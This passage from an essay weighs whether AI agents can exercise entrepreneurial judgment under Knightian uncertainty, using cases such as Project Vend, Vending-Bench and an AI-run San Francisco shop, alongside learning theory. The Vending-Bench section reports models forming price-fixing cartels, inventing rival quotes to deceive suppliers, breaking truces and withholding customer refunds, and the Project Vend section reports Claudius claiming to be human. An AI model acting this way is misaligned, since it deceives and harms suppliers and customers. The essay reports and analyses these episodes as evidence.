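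How much caution that chance justifies depends on its size. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns $12 million a round but ends in dismissal at the first slump, while a cautious one earns $8 million and survives. Over ten rounds the cautious player earns $80 million. If a slump has a probability of s in each round, the aggressive player can expect, in millions of dollars,

12 × [(1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … + (1 − s)¹⁰]

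which comes to 80 when s is about 7.5%. A player who has good reason to think slumps rarer than that should grow aggressively, and will look foolish if one comes anyway. The designers knew a slump was coming because they had put it there.

The researchers compared GPT-4o with only the two best students and the two best managers, who were probably lucky as well as skilful. If GPT-4o had been exactly as good as the other 344 participants, it would have had a 1 in 345 chance of outlasting them all. This makes its lead on profit more impressive than it looks, and its early dismissal weaker evidence against it.

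The game can show how players cope with events that surprise them, but not with events that would have surprised its designers, who had to decide beforehand how demand, prices and supplies would change in the slump. The executives' failure suggests that the fault was a common way of playing rather than something peculiar to machines.

### An office shop

Customers in a real shop can do things that no designer specified. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves.

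The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It offered a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff. After someone pointed this out, it said it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days. It also claimed to be human during parts of two days. Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of these faults.

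That prediction was fairly accurate. The second version used newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and could see what each item had cost. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Losing weeks became rare, and Anthropic counted the required checks among the most useful changes.

Adding an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds. It refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and so shared many weaknesses.

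Odd requests still caused trouble. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague mentioned a 1958 US law banning such contracts. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, staff convinced Claudius, without evidence, that one of them had won the job. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The staff were partly testing Claudius for fun, so these episodes are weak evidence of how often an ordinary shop would face similar situations.

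### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

Early models could barely manage a sequence of actions. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises a post in which Andon Labs recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.5 treated its bank account as hacked and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline in the original simulation. In the newer simulation, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, and Epoch AI describes even the top models as far below that. This estimate of what is possible does not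 show that a typical shopkeeper would do better than the models.

Newer models have not always scored higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model as better behaved than its predecessors but worse at running the business. Claude Fable 5 followed in June and scored below the older Opus 4.7 no matter how much it reasoned before acting, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

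In a competitive version, several models run rival machines and can email one another. In one run, Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, although it had earlier called price-fixing unethical and illegal. In other simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

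Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Claude also invented rival quotes to bargain with suppliers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

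These habits make the balances hard to interpret. In the simulation, refusing a refund has only the consequences that the designers included, whereas a real customer might sue, complain to the city or warn the neighbours. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip payments to customers because they were part of the simulation. A model can therefore earn more by treating customers in ways that real customers would punish, and its balance does not distinguish these gains from those it made by running the business well.

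### A shop with a three-year lease

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a physical shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) lists the terms as a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 to spend, a company credit card and two human employees. Luna was to make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and recruited the staff.

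Soon after the opening, Luna forecast a profit within three months. Its founders said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely, and they were right. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He was the only customer when he walked in. He asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna answered that the shop did not sell lollipops. Luna had also ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

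It isn't clear how much of the loss Luna caused. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would account for nearly all the missing money if Luna had to pay it. Humans made the biggest commitment in the business, since Andon Labs had signed the three-year lease, which costs $270,000 in total, far more than the sum Luna controlled. Andon Labs says its vending machines were profitable by the end of 2025 with the best models, while the shop and a café it opened in Stockholm were still losing money in September 2026.

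Luna needed a lot of human help to dismiss an employee for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its records for the policy and to consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. A co-founder thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

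### Mistakes that needed no new information

A shopkeeper can fail by doing familiar work badly or by mishandling something new. Only the second kind of failure is relevant to Knightian uncertainty, and most failures so far have been at familiar work. The table lists some of these, with the information that would have prevented each.

| Episode | What went wrong | Information that would have helped |
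|---|---|---|
| Tungsten cubes | Claudius quoted a price without looking up the cost | The wholesale price |
| Late employee | Luna lost track of its own policy | A document in Luna's records |
| Onion contract | Neither agent checked the law | A law in force since 1958 |
| Disputed chief executive | Claudius believed a claim about votes | A count of the votes |
| Slump in the car game | GPT-4o grew without allowing for a bad year | The history of slumps |

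All of this information existed when the agents made their mistakes. The onion contract and the disputed election are closer to Knight's problem, because nobody thought to mention them in the instructions. But many shopkeepers have never heard of the onion law either, and an agent can learn the sensible response to an unusual contract, which is to ask a lawyer.

To isolate the effect of novelty, researchers would need to compare people and agents before and after a surprise. Suppose human managers earn $100 a day and agents $80. A new law then disrupts the trade, and their earnings fall to $70 and $40. The agents now trail by $30, but they already trailed by $20, so the change in the gap is

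(70 − 40) − (100 − 80) = 10

dollars a day. Only that $10 would count as evidence that agents handle surprises worse. The rest is ordinary execution, which better tools have already improved.

The car game comes closest to this comparison, because GPT-4o led before the slump and was dismissed after it. But the same aggressive growth probably caused both the lead and the dismissal, so the game is not evidence of a separate weakness in dealing with surprises.

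### Votes and boards

A company's directors make fewer but larger decisions than a shopkeeper. According to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director in October 2025. A vote gives it real authority, but on a board of seven, for example, one vote changes a majority decision only when the other six directors split evenly. A record of when SKAI disagreed with the other directors, and of how those cases turned out, would help in evaluating its judgment.

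The same article describes an experiment by researchers at the business school INSEAD and Wharton's Mack Institute. Groups of people and a simulated board of several AI agents discussed the same business case, and evaluators rated them on eight criteria. The AI board did significantly better on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusion of all members and plans for carrying out the decision. Human groups lost focus, repeated themselves and overlooked data. The AI board was weaker at building trust and showing empathy.

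These ratings measure how well a board deliberates. Whoever wrote each case had already decided what the problem was and which facts were relevant, so even a thorough discussion could miss a competitor that the writer overlooked. Nobody carried out the decisions, so a high quality rating means that experts liked a decision and does not show that it would have made money.

Studies that rate business plans raise a similar difficulty. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) picked ten of 309 applications to a European start-up programme, five accepted and five rejected, and had GPT-3.5, a model already dated at the time, write its own version of each plan. Investors showed at least as much interest in the AI versions as in the originals, but the entrepreneurs had already chosen which businesses to propose.

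### Klein's limit

Peter Klein, one of the economists who developed the judgment-based theory of the firm, argues in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026) that AI excels at derived judgment, which works within goals someone else has set. He says it cannot exercise original judgment because it "cannot independently choose the ends themselves". He also thinks people must keep the final decision, since software cannot bear responsibility for the outcome.

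Klein's current definition of original judgment is broader than the one he and his co-authors gave in 2007, which covered an owner's decisions about his own assets. It now includes setting goals, ranking priorities and accepting responsibility. Choosing goals depends on an agent's abilities, but accepting responsibility depends partly on what courts, lenders and employees will recognise. If a model cannot choose goals, an improved one might, but no program could own a factory unless the law changed.

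Whether agents can exercise original judgment depends largely on which ends count. Luna's instructions set profit as its end, but Knight's manufacturer wants profit too, and his judgment concerns whether a bigger factory will bring it. If only the choice of an ultimate end makes judgment original, then his decision about the factory is a decision about means, which on Klein's account a program could make. If choosing a product or a market is enough, agents already do it. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) quotes an investor who met the founder of a start-up with no employees and a drug already in animal tests. She said AI agents had driven even the choice of disease. The account is second-hand and the drug may well fail, but the agents seem to have decided more than the details of someone else's plan.

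Klein could answer that everything the agents did was derived, because the founder had decided to start a drug company. On that definition, a program's judgment is derived whenever a person started the program, whatever it then decides. The judgment of a human chief executive whom shareholders hire to find new markets would also be derived. The term would then describe where her authority comes from, not how good her decisions are.

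A child who inherits a factory owns it and can lose it, even if a trustee makes the decisions. Luna, by contrast, made most of the daily decisions at Andon Market without owning anything. It told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the market, but Andon Labs holds the lease, employs the staff on guaranteed pay and bears the losses.

The case for tying judgment to ownership is stronger when it rests on who has something to lose. An essay published by Mises Wire treats investors in takeovers as entrepreneurs because they back their own beliefs about a firm's future and bear the uncertainty. Someone whose money is at stake has a reason to be careful, and employees have a reason to trust her promise of wages. Penalising a program for losses during training may make it similarly careful, but the penalty provides no money for wages if the business fails, so somebody with assets would still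 have to guarantee them.

Klein also warns that if agents take over routine decisions, fewer people will get to practice judgment, because managers learn it by making decisions that matter. The owner who is supposed to overrule Luna may then be less able to tell when he should. Klein's warning applies whether or not programs can judge.

### The entrepreneur of the gaps

*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its title adapts the phrase "God of the gaps", which refers to crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. As machines improve, defenders of human judgment can similarly credit it with whatever machines still cannot do. The paper tries to put the claim that AI lacks entrepreneurial judgment in a testable form, and concludes that by any such standard the claim is "in the process of being falsified".

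Even sympathetic scholars admit part of this complaint. Rapp (2022), in *From Knightian uncertainty to real‐structuredness*, writes that the notion of judgment has been "virtually a black box", and that scholars have written much about its effects but little about what it is.

*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment* also relates judgment to George Stigler's theory of search. Suppose sellers' prices for a machine are spread evenly between $100 and $200. The lowest of n quotes will average

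100 + 100 / (n + 1)

dollars. The sixth quote lowers this average by about $2.38 and the seventh by about $1.79, so a buyer who spends $2 on each enquiry should stop at six. A program can do this as well as a person, and if judgment is only a more complicated kind of search, it is hard to see why a program could not learn it.

But the buyer can calculate when to stop searching only because he knows the distribution of prices. A founder looking for a product that nobody sells starts without that knowledge. He can learn something about the distribution as he searches, as a player learns which coin she has, but only if he has the time and money to repeat the search. The analogy therefore fits many business decisions, but not the disputed ones, where the founder doesn't know the distribution and can't repeat the search enough to learn it.

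The phrase "in the process" also makes the argument hard to refute. Making a profit in an ordinary shopping street is a testable standard, and Andon Market had not met it by September 2026, but someone who expects success soon can treat each failure as temporary. A defender of human judgment can likewise treat each success as routine.

Ramoglou, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work?* that reasoning and understanding are themselves abilities to use language. They draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the usual doubt that language models handle words well but do not think. They also adopt Turing's idea of judging intelligence by performance, and propose separate tests for separate entrepreneurial tasks.

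Researchers used a language model to write the stories that entrepreneurs tell to win support, combining the rhetorical strategies of experts. In an experiment, the stories improved measurably when the model revised them with guidance from their intended audience. This is good evidence about persuasion but weaker evidence about judgment, because a founder can tell an excellent story about a product that nobody will buy. *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, in the Journal of Management Studies, points out that generative AI makes new business ideas plentiful but leaves entrepreneurs to find out which are real opportunities.

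Ramoglou and colleagues also write about augmenting entrepreneurs rather than replacing them, so they and Klein could agree on how a firm should use AI today. They disagree about whether the need for judgment is enough to put a task beyond a language model.

### A test with real money

A test of the claim about ability could give human managers and AI agents $100,000 each, let them choose any legal business, and compare the results after several years. People would sign contracts and carry boxes for the agents but give them no advice. If the agents earned as much as the managers, including after events that nobody had planned for, Klein would have to give up the claim about ability or base his argument on ownership. Talk of falsification would look premature if the agents matched the managers in quiet times but repeatedly fell behind after surprises, even with the same information and equally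 good tools. It would count against Ramoglou and colleagues if the ventures with the most persuasive stories raised the most money and then failed as often as the others.

Such a test would have to be large. If returns typically differ from the average by 60 percentage points, the comparison of 20 managers with 20 agents has a standard error of

60 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 19 points

so a true difference of 20 points could easily pass for luck. With 500 on each side the standard error falls to about 4 points. In September 2026 Andon Labs began to offer outsiders the platform that runs its shops, called Pion, partly so that many more such businesses could operate than it could manage itself. Its users will choose which businesses to hand over, however, and may keep the difficult ones for themselves, so a fair comparison would still need somebody to assign businesses to people and agents at random.

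No result of this kind would settle the claim about ownership. To settle it, a country would have to let a program hold property, and there would have to be evidence on whether workers and lenders accepted the program's promises without a human guarantor. If they did, the remaining difference between Luna and an owner would be how well each runs the shop.

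## What the cases share and how much distribution shift explains

A trial of human managers against AI agents would show which did better, but might not show why. The nine cases so far give some idea of the causes.

| Case | Outcomes listed in advance? | Would more of the same data have helped? | Did acting change the process? | Did people do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory extension | Profits and losses, but not their causes | A little | Yes, through prices and rivals | Not compared |
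| Forecasting tournaments | Yes, by the organisers | Yes | Hardly | About level in 2026 |
| Coin gamble and paper mill | Coin yes, mill only roughly | Coin no, mill a little | Coin no, mill yes | Not compared |
| House buying | Sale prices yes, new responses no | Past sales hardly, its own offers yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Powered flight | Yes | No, the published figures were wrong | It produced new evidence | Some did, Kelvin did not |
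| Ellsberg's urn | Yes | Yes, from repeated draws | No | No agreed standard |
| Image classifier | No | Hardly | No | Rarely compared |
| Driving abroad | Mostly | American miles hardly, local ones yes | Slightly | Probably at first |
| Company run by a model | In simulations yes, in shops no | Seldom, because the facts were available | Yes | Mixed |

The last column gives little support to the claim that people have an ability machines lack. The best comparison comes from the tournaments, where people and programs did about equally well, but every question there listed its possible answers. Hardly anyone has compared people with programs under the same conditions when some outcomes were missing from the list.

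Some of the failures involved no distribution shift. The odds of Peters's coin stay the same throughout, and Claudius could have looked up what its tungsten cubes cost.

### Three conditions under one name

Knight's logic teacher, James Creighton, taught that dividing things into A and not-A does not explain what the not-A things are. Townsend and colleagues think Knight was following this lesson when he split measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty, and so never meant "unmeasurable" as a full description. The cases show that the term is incomplete, because at least three different conditions can leave a decision-maker without a measured probability.

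Some shifts can be corrected because the new process produces outcomes soon enough, and cheaply enough, for someone to refit the rule. A self-driving car company can collect data in London with safety drivers on board, and a company that buys houses can vary its offers and record which ones owners accept. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study how best to combine a few outcomes from the new process with many from the old. Zillow's losses came partly from a shift of this kind, but it bought thousands of houses before the outcomes arrived.

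In other cases the decision-maker can put limits on a probability but cannot estimate it in time. Ellsberg's urn holds between 0 and 60 black balls. The manufacturer's chance of success lies between 56% and 86%, and he will learn nothing more until he has built the extension.

Finally, an outcome may be missing from the description altogether, as the payment holiday was from the lender's table. No range of probabilities covers it, because nobody has named the event the range would apply to.

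A single decision can involve all three. Suppose wages have risen since the manufacturer drew up his figures, a rival may enter his market, and the government is about to ban his product for a reason he has never considered. He can correct the wages and put bounds on the chance that the rival enters. Spare cash might help him survive the ban, but he cannot calculate how much to keep.

Distribution shift, defined narrowly as a change in probabilities over a fixed list of inputs and outcomes, explains the cases of the wages and the rival. It does not cover the case of the ban until someone adds "product illegal" to the list. Even with a complete list, a learner has no guarantee that its rule will still work after a shift.

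### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose every loan in the lender's table was for an odd number of hundreds of dollars, from $100 to $9,900, and every borrower repaid. Her new applicants all want an even number of hundreds, from $200 to $10,000. In world A they will all repay, and in world B they will all default. She sees the same table and the same applications in both worlds, so she will make the same decisions. Each decision is right in one world and wrong in the other, so her error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or higher.

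Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) use pairs of worlds like these for their proofs in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner has old cases with outcomes and new cases without them. They prove that for any learner and any amount of such data, there is a world in which the learner has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the new cases wrong. This is true even under covariate shift, where the link between a borrower's description and the outcome stays the same. World B technically meets that condition, because the old and new cases have no loan amounts in common.

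They also consider two other conditions. One is that the new cases look like the old ones, and the other is that some single rule, from the family the learner may use, works well on both. Adding either condition to covariate shift is not enough for a guarantee, but earlier work had shown that the two conditions together are enough. For any rule in the family,

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + d + λ

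Here d is the largest difference between the shares of old and new cases in any range of loan amounts, and λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any one rule can achieve. Suppose the lender uses only cut-off rules, which predict repayment below some amount and default above it. Her error on old loans is zero and d is 2%. In world A λ is also zero, so her error on new loans is at most 2%, but in world B λ is 98%, so the formula gives an upper limit of 100%.

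She can calculate d from the applications alone, but λ depends on outcomes she doesn't yet have. To use the formula, she must assume a value for λ, as the manufacturer had to assume how often badly reasoned extensions succeed.

The same problem limits reweighting, the usual correction for covariate shift. Suppose her old loans were spread evenly between nothing and $10,000, and only those between $7,000 and $9,000 defaulted. The best single cut-off is $7,000, which wrongly refuses 10% of borrowers. All her new applicants want between $9,000 and $10,000, so without reweighting she refuses everyone. Reweighting counts only the old loans of that size, which were all repaid, so she lends to everyone. This cuts her error from 100% to zero if the new applicants are like the old ones, but may raise it from zero to 100% if they are not, and her data look the same either way. Ben-David and colleagues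 show that reweighting can fail this way even when covariate shift holds, again by giving the old and new cases slightly different amounts.

Another remedy trains a network to describe cases so that old and new ones look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* shows with a counterexample that achieving this and classifying old cases accurately does not guarantee success on new ones. The network might, for instance, match reliable new borrowers with old defaulters. Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but it may still need a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that the number of cases required can grow without limit as the number of possible descriptions grows, though most of those cases do not need known outcomes.

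Odd and even amounts are a contrived example, and a sensible lender would bet on world A. But every past case differs from every future case in at least one way, its date. Anyone who learns from past cases must assume that the date matters only in certain ways, and a table of those cases cannot confirm that assumption.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to learning in general, including learning from a process that does not change. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who guesses each morning whether her oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three,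 and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error rate of one half, even one that always bets against the pattern so far.

David Wolpert, who published the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this conclusion depends entirely on weighting all possible learning situations equally. Under that weighting, a third morning is no likelier to be tasty than bad even after two tasty ones, so using it means assuming from the start that nobody can learn anything. They say Wolpert has not justified this assumption.

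A weaker theorem holds without it. For any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which that method does badly and another does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, that suits only some situations.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is less damaging than it sounds, because many standard algorithms take a set of assumptions, called a model, as an input alongside the data. The theory can then show that an algorithm makes good use of whatever model it receives. For example, relative to the model, choosing the formula that fits past loans best is better than choosing the one that fits worst. But someone still has to supply the model. If the lender has a program choose it using older data, the program's way of choosing is another bias she has to justify.

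Judgment in Knight's sense arguably enters in the choice of model. The theorems show that a learner needs assumptions that do not come from the data, but they give no reason to think that a manufacturer would choose better assumptions than a program would.

### Whether people are exempt

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) treats scientists as learning algorithms. If two scientists favour the same methods but choose between them differently, the theorems give no reason, before any assumptions about the world, to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, however, that the theorems apply only to rules that specify a conclusion for every set of data, and that everyday human reasoning may not work like that.

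The example of the two worlds does not depend on how the lender reasons. Suppose she decides by a feeling she could never write down. If nothing she perceives or remembers differs between the worlds, she is equally likely to lend to a given applicant in both, and her expected errors still add up to 100%. She can do better only if something does differ, such as how nervous the applicants are. She then has evidence that her table lacks, and someone could in principle collect it for a program too.

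These results therefore apply to people as well as machines. Anyone who claims that machines face a special limit needs the further premise that people have something programs cannot have.

### Experiments, instincts, ownership and competition

People can run experiments. The lender could make one loan to a new applicant and learn which world she is in from whether he repaid it. Cheap tests like this loan and the wind tunnel give people a large advantage over a learner that only reads old records. But programs can experiment too, as the one that searched for cap sets did, so any learner that can act has this advantage. The advantage also disappears when a decision cannot be tried on a small scale, like the sale of the paper firm's only mill.

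Perhaps people start with better assumptions because evolution removed ancestors whose assumptions were bad. This fits the theorems on inductive bias, and it may explain why a forager distrusts an unknown mushroom. Ben-David and colleagues remark that adaptation to new conditions clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as for machine learning. But our ancestors did not choose between paper and batteries, and inherited assumptions may mislead us in a modern market. Kelvin and Newcomb had the same ancestry as the Wrights and still misjudged flight. Programmers can also build assumptions into a program, and a language model may learn some of ours from human writing. If people have an advantage, it is one of degree, and it should show up in tests that give people and programs few examples of something new.

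Bearing the losses doesn't help anyone tell world A from world B. Programs can't own the assets under current law, so the premise is specific to machines, but it doesn't show whose decision would have been better.

Selection among competing firms is a more interesting candidate, because a market can adapt even when no firm knows which world it is in. Suppose ten lenders decide independently, each with an even chance of choosing the right policy. The chance that all ten are wrong is about 0.1%. If they all buy the same program, and it has an even chance of being right, that chance rises to 50%. A market of people might therefore cope better than a market of programs, provided that people's mistakes differ more than programs' mistakes do. This is plausible while a few companies supply most of the software, but it could change if firms deliberately bought different programs. Even then, selection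 does little for a manufacturer with only one factory.

### Whether futures are computable

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, base their case for a limit on what any computation can do. They divide Knightian uncertainty into four connected problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. For the manufacturer, these mean roughly that he lacks relevant facts, that present facts do not in practice determine what will happen, that other people may invent something, and that he and his rivals react to each other. They accept that AI helps entrepreneurs predict, but argue that these problems contain areas of "computational irreducibility" where AI is of limited use.

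A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by working through every step. Steady growth is reducible because a formula gives the result directly. Sales that grow 1% a month, for example, are multiplied by 1.01⁶⁰ over five years. There may be no such formula for the prices of ten firms that reset them each month in response to one another. To find the prices in month 60, someone might have to work through the first 59 months.

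This premise is weaker than it looks. A computer can work through 59 months in a fraction of a second if it knows how each firm reacts, so the serious obstacles are not knowing how firms react and the chance that one does something new. An irreducible process may also have stable averages, as fires do for Knight's insurer. The manufacturer only needs to know whether his chance of success is above 60%, not next year's exact prices.

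Competitive recursion is harder to deal with. If two firms each simulate the other, each simulation must include the rival's simulation of it, and so on without end, so both must stop at some point and guess. A faster computer would let a firm simulate more layers, but a rival with an equally fast one could simulate just as many. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* raises the related possibility that AI agents exploring markets at superhuman speed could quickly eliminate every valuable position. A firm's profit would then depend more on whether its rivals also had a program than on how good its own was.

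People face all four problems as well. An entrepreneur's brain cannot shortcut an irreducible process, and she too must at some point stop guessing what her rivals expect her to expect. Townsend's earlier paper with Hunt and Rady attributes to Knight a belief that the future is really undetermined. This premise differs from irreducibility, since a fully determined process can be irreducible, but it also applies to everyone. Their argument therefore supports a limit on AI but does not show that people escape it. To show that, they would need to add that people deal with these problems by some means other than computation, and that those means work.

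Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) replied in the same journal with *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*. The reply has the earlier date because Townsend and colleagues' paper was available before its print publication. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Jeffery McMullen, a co-author of the reply, also wrote a 2018 paper with Townsend and Hunt on defining Knightian uncertainty, and *Navigating the Fog* (2024) cites it.

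The reply's title presents Knight's concept as open to revision, whereas Townsend and colleagues use it as a standard that AI must meet. Ramoglou makes two claims elsewhere that could support such a revision. In *Knowable opportunities in an unknowable future?* he holds that nobody can know in advance that an opportunity is real, but that people can know some of its ingredients, to an extent that depends on the context. A manufacturer might learn that customers want his product and that he can make it cheaply, and still not know whether it will be profitable. On this view, the limit applies to people as well as machines, and a program could be useful just by establishing more of the ingredients.

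The other premise comes from Ramoglou and colleagues' paper on language models and entrepreneurial work. They treat reasoning as a skill in using language and judge it by performance. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether a program's internal workings resemble human judgment.

*Opportunity Search in the Era of GenAI*, by Ramoglou, Chandra and a third co-author, proposes that machines generate ideas and people select among them to reduce false positives. But generating more ideas can increase the share of false positives even if people's checks are as accurate as before. Suppose a founder has 100 ideas, of which 5 are good, and her checks accept 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. She accepts 4 good ideas and about 5 bad ones. If a language model then gives her 10,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, the same checks accept 16 good ideas and about 499 bad ones. The share of good ideas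 among those she accepts falls from 46% to 3%.

She clearly needs better checks, which is a good reason to value the ability to say no to a compelling idea, which the Journal of Management Studies summary of related work calls restraint. But the arithmetic is the same whoever does the checking. Giving that job to people makes sense only if they reject bad ideas more reliably than a program would. A company could test this by having both screen the same proposals, then funding a random sample of the ones each rejected.
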